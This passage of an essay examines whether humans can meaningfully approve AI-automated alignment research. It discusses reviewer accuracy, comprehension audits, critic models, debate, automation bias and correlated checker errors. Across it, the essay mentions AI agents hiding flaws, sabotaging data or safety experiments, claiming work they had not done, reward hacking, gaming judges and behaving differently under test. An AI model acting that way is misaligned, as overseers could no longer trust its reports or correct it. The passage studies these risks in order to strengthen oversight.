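The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but newer models may do better. If they do, checking could become harder. These two papers were easy to reject, but a stronger agent might write a clear, well-supported paper with one serious mistake that could take a reviewer days to find.

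Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, because many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise, a convincing safety argument could contain a critical mistake that neither people nor AI agents notice. The developer would then be confident that the next model was aligned when it wasn't. A proposer might also hide a flaw on purpose, which would make it harder to find.

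Mistakes can also get through because of how people choose among proposals. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting alignment strategies that look promising to reviewers also favours strategies that fool them. Suppose agents propose 1,000 safety methods, of which 20 work. A reviewer who passes 80% of the working methods and 10% of the others will approve 16 that work and 98 that don't, so 86% of the approved methods fail. With a smaller set in which half the methods worked, a much lower share of the approved methods would fail. If AI makes proposals easier to produce but worse on average, the reviewer needs better checks to keep the same failure rate.

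### How much do human reviewers catch?

Peer review gives some idea of what experts can find by reading research. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) tested 607 reviewers for the journal BMJ on three medical papers, each with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper. Short training had little effect, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.7 and 3.0.

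A reviewer who finds 2.6 of nine errors has caught about 29%. Three independent reviewers at that rate would together catch

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 64%.

Reviewers would together catch fewer errors if they tended to miss the same ones. Journal reviewers usually work from the paper alone, so an approver who has the code and logs, and time to read them, should be able to do better.

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested the consistency of its decisions by giving the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Leike is more impressed by the agreement, which he puts at 77%. He estimates that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, so the reviewers got a useful signal for roughly 1% of the effort.

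But 77% sounds better than it is, because most papers get rejected. The figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees choosing a quarter at random would agree on

0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of the decisions. The real committees got about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They could also agree and both be wrong, for example if they shared a preference for fashionable topics.

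Reviewing an idea before anyone has tried it is harder still. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or an AI model. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had rated the AI model's higher. New reviewers then judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human experts' on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and their lead disappeared. An approver who likes a written proposal should therefore see at least a small trial before approving anything larger.

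### The cost of replication

An approver can also ask the team to repeat an experiment. Repeating the new grader's small trial may take little compute. But to test whether the new grader improves the full-size model, the company would need at least one extra full-size run with the old grader for comparison.

Suppose, for illustration, that a full-size run costs $50 million, and that scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation σ of 1 point. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs roughly

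*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

runs with each grader. A 3-point gain would take two runs of each, at a total cost of $200 million. A 1-point gain would take 16 of each and cost $1.6 billion. No company would spend that much to confirm a single point.

Like Wei's diet, a change to a large model can be much cheaper to propose than to verify. One extra $50 million run would cost nearly 2,800 times as much as the entire search in Anthropic's April experiment, which cost $18,000.

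The team has several cheaper options:

- It can recalculate the reported score from the saved outputs. This catches a wrong number, but not a lucky training run.
- It can repeat the comparison at 1% of the cost per run. The 32 runs for a 1-point gain would then cost $16 million, but someone would still have to argue that the result holds at full size.
- If the new grader affects only the last tenth of training, the team can train two copies from the same checkpoint, one with each grader. The comparison adds about $5 million to the cost of the main run. It can't show what would happen if the company used the grader for longer.

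Testing several changes together also saves money. With seven proposed changes, the team could do eight small runs and include each change in four of them, balanced so that the effects of the other six cancel out. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would take 32 runs, four for the unchanged system and four for each change. The eight-run design assumes that the changes don't affect one another. If a new grader increases cheating only when combined with a new set of practice tasks, the team could blame the wrong change or miss the problem.

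The approver will rarely get a full-size comparison. They will have to judge from smaller trials whether to expect the same result in the large model, which requires some understanding of how the change works.

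## How much must the approver understand?

The Beijing scientists required human approval but set no standard for what the human had to know. Twenty people from universities, companies, civil society and government later held a two-day workshop to address this. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents the workshop's four recommendations.

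Two of them apply by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. The group defined this as the point where losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. By then, developers should be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power. They should also thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that the systems are safe. The other two apply before AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities. Developers should tell their home governments quickly about new dangers and protect their software from theft, including by the AI systems themselves.

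Clymer and colleagues write that developers should both know and "fully understand" the details of training and testing. They worry that an agent with its own aims could commit sabotage by hiding something harmful in training data or falsifying a safety experiment. A developer who knew only what the agent had reported would miss it. For the same reason, they would let developers rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence only with a compelling justification for trusting those systems.

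The recommendation to "fully understand" covers data, safeguards and experiments. It doesn't require explaining why a large neural network gives a particular answer, which nobody can do. For the coding grader, a person would have to know what it rewards and how the trial worked, but not what each weight in the successor does. Finding out whether anyone has this understanding is harder than defining it.

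### An oral examination without AI answers

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way to find out, which they call a comprehension audit. It resembles a thesis defence:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge, preferably from outside the company, follow its experiments, code and planned releases. They pick a contribution, meaning a piece of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a new training recipe made up of hundreds of code changes. They choose some contributions for their importance, some because the records suggest that nobody looked closely, and some at random.
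2. They study the work and prepare questions without telling the team.
3. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, so that its members can't make up for what they didn't know.
4. In the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They also have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
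5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
6. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime.

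The required depth depends on the subject:

| Required depth | What it covers | For the coding grader |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process that led to it | What the grader does with code that never finishes running |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Where the six-point gain came from, and which results looked odd |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than experts in the field generally know |

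Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits, which Claude Fable generated and they edited. In one, a team has built software that tries different training settings and automatically promotes the best model. The team lead explains the design well and says the software excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, the team finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A crashed run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every code change and the automated tests had passed.

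In the other audit, an engineer got a strange benchmark result, reran the test and reported only the second score. She can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes, because she can explain what she did and sees the weakness when the auditor points it out. A pass therefore means people understand their work, but an approver could still have good reason to reject that work.

The audit also allows a team to divide the knowledge, as long as somebody can answer each important question. This is realistic for a large project, but it does not meet the tracing condition, which requires one person to have both the understanding and the responsibility. Suppose one engineer knows that the new grader accepts code that times out, and another knows that the new practice tasks often cause timeouts. Each could answer questions about their own part without realising that together the changes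 reward code that never finishes. An executive who signs off on the successor may know neither fact.

### How many audits does it take?

Suppose a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random. The chance that every one passes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance *p* of finding at least one failure is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*).

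With a failure rate of 25% and a target of 99%, *n* comes to 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

At a failure rate of 1%, auditors would need 459 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, so random selection is impractical for finding rare failures. The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognised only 60%, they would detect failures in 15% of cases when the true rate was 25%, and would need 29 audits instead of 17.

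Seventeen audits can show that a company is losing its understanding of its own research, but they provide little assurance for any particular approval. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 250 would fail an audit, the auditors will find about four of them, and the company may use the other 246 in its next model. Before anyone approves a successor, the auditors should therefore examine the people responsible for its most important changes, whether or not random selection picks them.

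### Objections, and a pilot nobody has run

No AI company has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. They answer several objections:

- Nobody understands deep learning well enough to pass. This is why the audit expects so little about a model's internals.
- Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues want a separate board to oversee the auditors and, ideally, a legal requirement for audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. But few organisations have the expertise, and there are few companies to audit.
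- The audit could turn engineers into scapegoats. They propose that a failure should never affect anyone's performance review. That would help, though a team whose exam holds up a major release will feel the pressure whatever the policy is.
- Competition could lead companies to weaken the audits. Their best answer is to make audits compulsory for everyone.
- AI systems could do the reviewing instead. They reply that this can't replace human understanding until someone makes a strong safety case for it.

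A proposed pilot of 22 audits over about three months would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the initial training. If the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the exam was too easy. A company could reduce this ambiguity by secretly including a few people who had read only a summary of the work, because the exam would be too easy if they passed too.

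### Approving a drug without knowing how it works

An obvious objection is that people approve things they don't understand, often with good results. US law requires a drug company to show through well-controlled studies that its drug works, but not to explain how. The Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it helps. If nobody knows a drug's mechanism, the company only has to state this on the label. An approver could likewise accept a new grader because it did well in good trials, just as researchers used batch normalisation for years while apparently wrong about why it worked.

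I think approval without comprehension can be meaningful for some changes, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far in calling it meaningless. For example, if a new kernel gives the same outputs as the old one in less time, the approver doesn't need to know why it is faster.

The comparison with drug approval is weaker for a successor model. Patients take the same compound that the company tested, whereas a developer may test a new grader with a model a hundred times smaller than the successor. Testing the finished model removes this problem. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, whereas a patient's liver processes a drug the same way inside and outside a trial.

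A bad drug can also do harm for years before anyone notices. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Doctors could then stop prescribing it. A company that finished a new model every month or two would produce 30 to 60 models in five years, and a flawed early model could have written training data and code for many of the later ones.

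Drug regulators also require a detailed understanding of everything except how the drug works. The company has to know what is in the tablet, how the factory makes it and how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. In the EU, a suitably qualified person must certify each batch. Comprehension audits similarly require deep knowledge of how people built and tested the system, but only limited knowledge of why it works. So drug approval is a good argument against requiring a theory of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't justify letting an approver sign without knowing how the team ran the trial.

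### Are people keeping up with the code?

Companies publish a lot about how much work their AI systems do, but almost nothing about how well their staff understand that work. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from code review.

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted comments on pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. In early 2024, human reviewers left about 4.0 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on pull requests with no sign of AI use and 1.4 on those with some sign of it.

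Much of this fall comes from the changes getting bigger. The same data imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use, and to 770 with it. Comments per pull request also fell by about a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell less. It stayed close to 80% where there was no sign of AI use and was 71% where there was some. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, it fell from about half to 20%, although it was 44% in repositories active throughout the study.

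The number of comments a reviewer leaves doesn't prove how much they understood, because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, and took this as a sign that reviewers were engaging more actively. It could also mean that there was more to fix.

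*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. After ten months the company had roughly reached the goal, and it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved without comment.

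Yet developers didn't have to undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. This is the best evidence here against the demanding view, since people apparently read less closely and little went wrong. But counting undone and repaired changes only detects faults that somebody notices. This company sells a customer-support product, and bugs in it tend to produce complaints. If a grader taught a model to cheat, the model's benchmark scores might go up, and the fault could go unnoticed.

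Some OpenAI researchers say openly that they and their colleagues have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to have another copy of Astra read Astra's output. He added that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. If these two are typical of the company, staff there stopped reading the code within about a year.

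Reading less may also make people worse at it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, and the others had only documentation and web search. According to The Decoder, the two groups took about 23 and 25 minutes over two tasks, which was not a significant difference. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant scored about 50% and the other group about 65%.

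How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use it, so the stronger ones may simply have been those who asked about concepts. The experiment also tested beginners in a single session. A senior researcher who has built ten graders by hand would probably lose much less by delegating the eleventh, but the people who approve models in five years may never have built one.

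### When oversight becomes empty

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that as people lose understanding, oversight fails suddenly rather than gradually. While the AI system works well, its performance hides what people have forgotten. When something unusual happens, they need to work out which assumption failed, and can't. The paper calls the level of understanding below which this happens the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. People below it can still click "approve", but their approval no longer provides real oversight.

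To stay above the threshold, a person must be able to find errors in a plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being very good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. Someone who spots that the grader's results look wrong, but can't work out why, may have to ask the agent that designed the grader.

Lin and colleagues argue that people's ability to handle problems collapses suddenly at some threshold, but they haven't measured such a collapse and don't say where the threshold lies. People might instead lose the ability gradually, with one kind of problem after another. Their advice applies in either case. They recommend occasional tests without AI help, such as planting a bug and asking the responsible engineer to diagnose it. If people can't pass, the company should change how they work with the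 AI system, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can pass, rather than leave them in place to take the blame.

Chan and colleagues describe the problem as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose agents produce 400 contributions a month, each of which takes a person three hours to understand, and the company's reviewers have 800 hours a month between them. Understanding every contribution would take 1,200 hours, so the gap is 400 hours. If the agents' output doubles and the reviewers' hours stay the same, the gap quadruples to 1,600 hours.

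They suggest several ways for companies to track the gap:

- Instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a realistic test environment, and record how often the company's normal oversight catches it.
- Measure how much time researchers spend reviewing AI-generated work.
- Take a random sample of that work, and record what kind of review each piece had and when anyone found its defects.
- Each time someone approves a major training run, ask how far AI shaped the decision, for example whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes.
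- List what AI systems may do without human approval.

The sabotage test comes closest to measuring whether an approver would have refused a bad proposal. But Bodkin and colleagues object that these measurements don't establish when a company should stop. A manager can watch review time fall from ten hours a week to six and then to three without ever having to make a decision, whereas a failed comprehension audit pauses a release.

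Governments may soon ask for similar numbers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representative Pat Harrigan introduced with George Whitesides in August 2026, would let federal evaluators request estimates of unreviewed work. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also require federal tests of frontier models before release to measure how well they can do AI research on their own. Harrigan's office says participation in the evaluations would remain voluntary.

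An estimate of unreviewed work depends on what a company counts as review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an approval without comment would presumably count, even if the reviewer had barely read the change. Evaluators would learn more if they also asked how many teams could explain their work without AI help.

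## Does AI assistance make human evaluators more accurate?

People who can't explain a proposal without AI help might still judge it better with that help. For the new coding grader, help could take three main forms. An AI critic could read the patch and list possible flaws. Two AI systems could debate, one arguing for the grader and the other against it, and the approver would decide which was right. Or an AI checker could give the approver its own verdict, perhaps with reasons and a confidence score.

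AI assistance can make a person more accurate even when the AI would be more accurate alone. If an approver judges 60% of proposals correctly alone and 80% with an AI checker's help, but the checker alone judges 90% correctly, the company would make fewer mistakes by relying only on the checker. So it matters whether an experiment compared the assisted person with the person alone, the AI alone, or both.

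### Critics that point out flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early OpenAI experiment in which people looked for problems in short summaries of longer texts. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had planted. Reviewers who saw up to eight AI-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without them. The two groups' criticisms were valid about equally often (71% and 73%), so the assisted reviewers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

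Evaluators with AI assistance still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models. A critic model that reports no flaws may therefore still have information that the approver needs.

Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, so that they could check whether a reviewer had found them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors who reviewed the code, though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically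 spent about 50 minutes on each example.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They mainly helped by removing false alarms, since their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones.

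CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem and a second person reviewed the answer, the critique led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

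The programs were short, and most of the bugs were each confined to one place. A flaw in the new coding grader might depend on several files, or show up only after a model has trained against the grader for days. A critic that points to a line that looks wrong still can't show the approver what the successor will learn from the grader.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone could still recognise the better argument.

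The most encouraging results come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They gave AI models a science-fiction story and asked human judges, who couldn't read it, to choose between two answers to a question about it. In debate, two models each argued for a different answer over three rounds. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could see questions put to the model.

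| Judges | No help | One AI adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges made more accurate decisions when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive. This matters for an approver who relies on one fluent explanation, because a more persuasive adviser may just be better at defending a mistake.

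But the debaters had the story and the judges didn't, and software marked which quotations really came from it. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. Someone judging the coding grader can check a quoted line of code in the same way, but not a claim about how a future model will behave, because that model doesn't exist yet.

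Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate without the hidden story. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Extra rounds of debate didn't improve accuracy.

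In a more realistic setup, the adviser argued for the answer it believed was correct. Judges followed this adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a proposal whose hidden flaw could do serious damage.

Experiments with newer models haven't settled whether AI assistance makes human evaluators more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. AI judges with personas modelled on those people were more accurate, at 78.5%.

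In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. They collected 507 human judgments across several set-ups, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%).

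The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't much better than tossing a coin. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the group with a single adviser, which left it more room to improve. The debaters had no tool for verifying quotations and only 100 words per turn, so this was a harder test than Khan and colleagues' and probably closer to what an approver would face.

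AI judges gave mixed results in the same experiments. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A company that plans to replace the human judge with a cheaper model would have to test that particular model.

Developers can also train models through debate, using the judge's decisions as the reward. Carro and colleagues describe 2026 work by Kenton and others in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. But in a study by Wells and others, debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses even as accuracy in mathematics improved.

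### When people see the AI's verdict

Showing evaluators a verdict is the simplest way to help them, but it carries the greatest risk of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%.

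Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence as showing that combinations are more likely to succeed when people start out better than the AI, or when the AI does part of the task instead of all of it.

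Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used this to design a fact-checking experiment. Their AI checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini with 87.7% accuracy, while individual people averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, it got 60.5% right, while the majority vote of several people got 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

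The researchers then varied what people saw when they judged the difficult sentences. Unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations selected by the checker raised this to 73.3%. When people also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence score, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided individuals.

The reason is that the effect of assistance depended on whether the checker was right. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy on the cases it got right, but did significantly worse than unaided people on the cases it got wrong. Evidence alone helped less when the checker was right, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, but did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Warning people that the AI might be mistaken didn't stop them from relying on it too much.

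People did not over-rely on a short debate that showed them one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", but it did not improve their judgments either. They may have ignored it. For the coding grader, this suggests showing the approver the failing examples and the lines of code before any recommendation.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a related kind of help, in which GPT-4 wrote long answers and then guided some participants as they checked those answers online. The paper concludes that it is hard to help people who already have answers from an AI that is right most of the time. An approver would be in the same position if an AI system's proposals were usually sound.

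### What happens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments measured one group of people against one generation of models, but an approver's ability will stay roughly the same while the models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) tried to predict the effect of this growing gap by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system.

The framework uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *d* points, the weaker player's expected score is

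1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

which is about 9% for a gap of 400. But general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at oversight. In the model, a player's skill at a particular game rises with general ability only between two plateaus. Below the lower one the player is too weak for the task, and above the upper one extra ability no longer helps. The same gap in general ability can therefore be decisive in one task and matter little in another.

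Engels applied this to nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. They come from AI models playing games, so they don't estimate how often a human approver would succeed. The difference between the games is more informative than any one figure, because a company that had tested its oversight only through debate could badly overestimate its chance of finding a backdoor in an AI-written training program.

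Smaller steps between models make each check easier, but they also add more checks that could fail.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A strong checker can still be a poor choice if it tends to miss the same flaws as the system that wrote the proposal, a problem called correlated errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are, and had AI judges such as Google's Gemma 2 assess answers from dozens of other models.

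Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of them. If they actually agreed on 95%, they would have covered (95 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 72%, of the distance from independence to complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure follows this logic but also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

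They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, using another company's model as a checker would give less protection than it seems to. It would probably still give more than using a second copy of the proposer, which is what Anthropic did in its August study of automated alignment researchers.

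How the approver and the AI checker work together matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that the approver working alone would miss 70% of serious flaws and the AI checker would miss 20%.

| Arrangement | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|
| The approver works alone | 70% |
| Both judge separately, either can block, and their errors are independent | 14% |
| Both judge separately, but the approver misses everything the checker misses | 20% |
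| The approver follows the checker | 20% |
| The approver follows a checker that shares the proposer's blind spots and also misses 70% | 70% |

When both judge separately, a flaw gets through only if both miss it. With miss rates *h* for the human and *c* for the checker, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the chance is

*hc* + ρ√(*h*(1 − *h*)*c*(1 − *c*)).

If the approver and the checker make errors independently, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. In the worst case, the approver misses every flaw that the checker misses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. The chance is then 20%, the same as with the checker alone.

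Following the checker is still much better than the approver's own 70% miss rate, as long as the checker misses only 20% of flaws. The danger is the case in the last row, where the approver sees the same confident reports and signs the same form, but 70% of flaws get through, as many as if they had worked alone. If the approver had kept judging separately, and their errors were independent of the checker's, 49% would have got through.

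A company should therefore measure the checker's miss rate on flaws from the model that writes the proposals. A checker that misses 20% of the bugs that human contractors inserted may miss a different share of the bugs that a model overlooks in its own work. Approvers should also record a judgment before they see the checker's verdict, which Jain and colleagues cite as one way to reduce over-reliance. However, two separate checks will refuse more sound proposals than one. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, and the errors are independent, the two together will refuse almost 10%.

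Carro and colleagues found some direct evidence for using different models. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven AI judges from a mixture of models, but lowered it slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges tended to adopt the majority view whether or not it was right, and in the panels of copies, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

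### Where help improved accuracy

None of these experiments asked people to approve a change to an AI model, and their measures of success differ. In those where help improved people's judgments, one or more of these conditions held:

- The AI gave people something specific that they could check, such as a described bug, a quotation from a source or a verified passage of the story.
- The AI had useful information or ability that the person lacked. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and others in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
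- People judged the cases where they still had an advantage. When Jain and colleagues sent only the checker's least confident cases to people and showed them its evidence, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.
- Several people judged separately and then voted. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, votes weighted by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while discussion among the human judges after the debate added nothing.
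- The help suited the people's current skill. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence that had helped them before no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A company would have to keep measuring its approvers with and without help, even if the checker stayed the same.

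## Is approval based on AI-assisted evaluation still human judgment?

An approver could make fewer mistakes with AI help and still not be the one who judges. Suppose an AI evaluator tests the new coding grader, reads its code and writes a two-page report recommending approval. The approver finds the report sensible and signs. This may or may not satisfy a rule that requires human approval. Better accuracy wouldn't settle the question, because the approver would have even less to add if the evaluator were always right.

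People who think about this tend towards one of three positions:

- Relying on instruments and experts is ordinary human judgment.
- Relying on a process is justified if people know that the process is reliable.
- Judgment is lost when the human could not notice an error or contest it.

### Relying on someone who knows

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed countless things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B can reasonably believe it too. B's evidence is about A and the work A has done, and B may not understand A's reasons.

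Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team got a given number in their own paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

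By this standard, an approver who relies on a colleague's tests is still judging, and an AI evaluator could in principle take the colleague's place. But the approver needs good reasons to believe the evaluator did the work, and the agents in Lee and colleagues' study often claimed to have completed work they hadn't. An approver who asks a second AI system to confirm the first one's work is still relying on AI. Hardwig notes that checking experts by asking other experts only lengthens the chain of reliance, which must end with somebody who has the evidence.

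Hardwig's argument also makes it hard for an approver to say no. A layperson can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether they are any good, so he thinks it is irrational to overrule someone you accept as an expert. He makes an exception where the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. An approver who accepted the AI evaluator as the expert would therefore have to follow its judgment, unless they had reason to distrust it.

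Approving a proposal involves more than believing the evaluator. Suppose it estimates a 3% chance that the new grader will make the successor cheat more. The approver may have no better estimate and defer to it completely, but they still have to decide whether a six-point gain in coding is worth that risk. Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and evidence about the grader can't determine how much risk a company should accept.

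### Relying on a process

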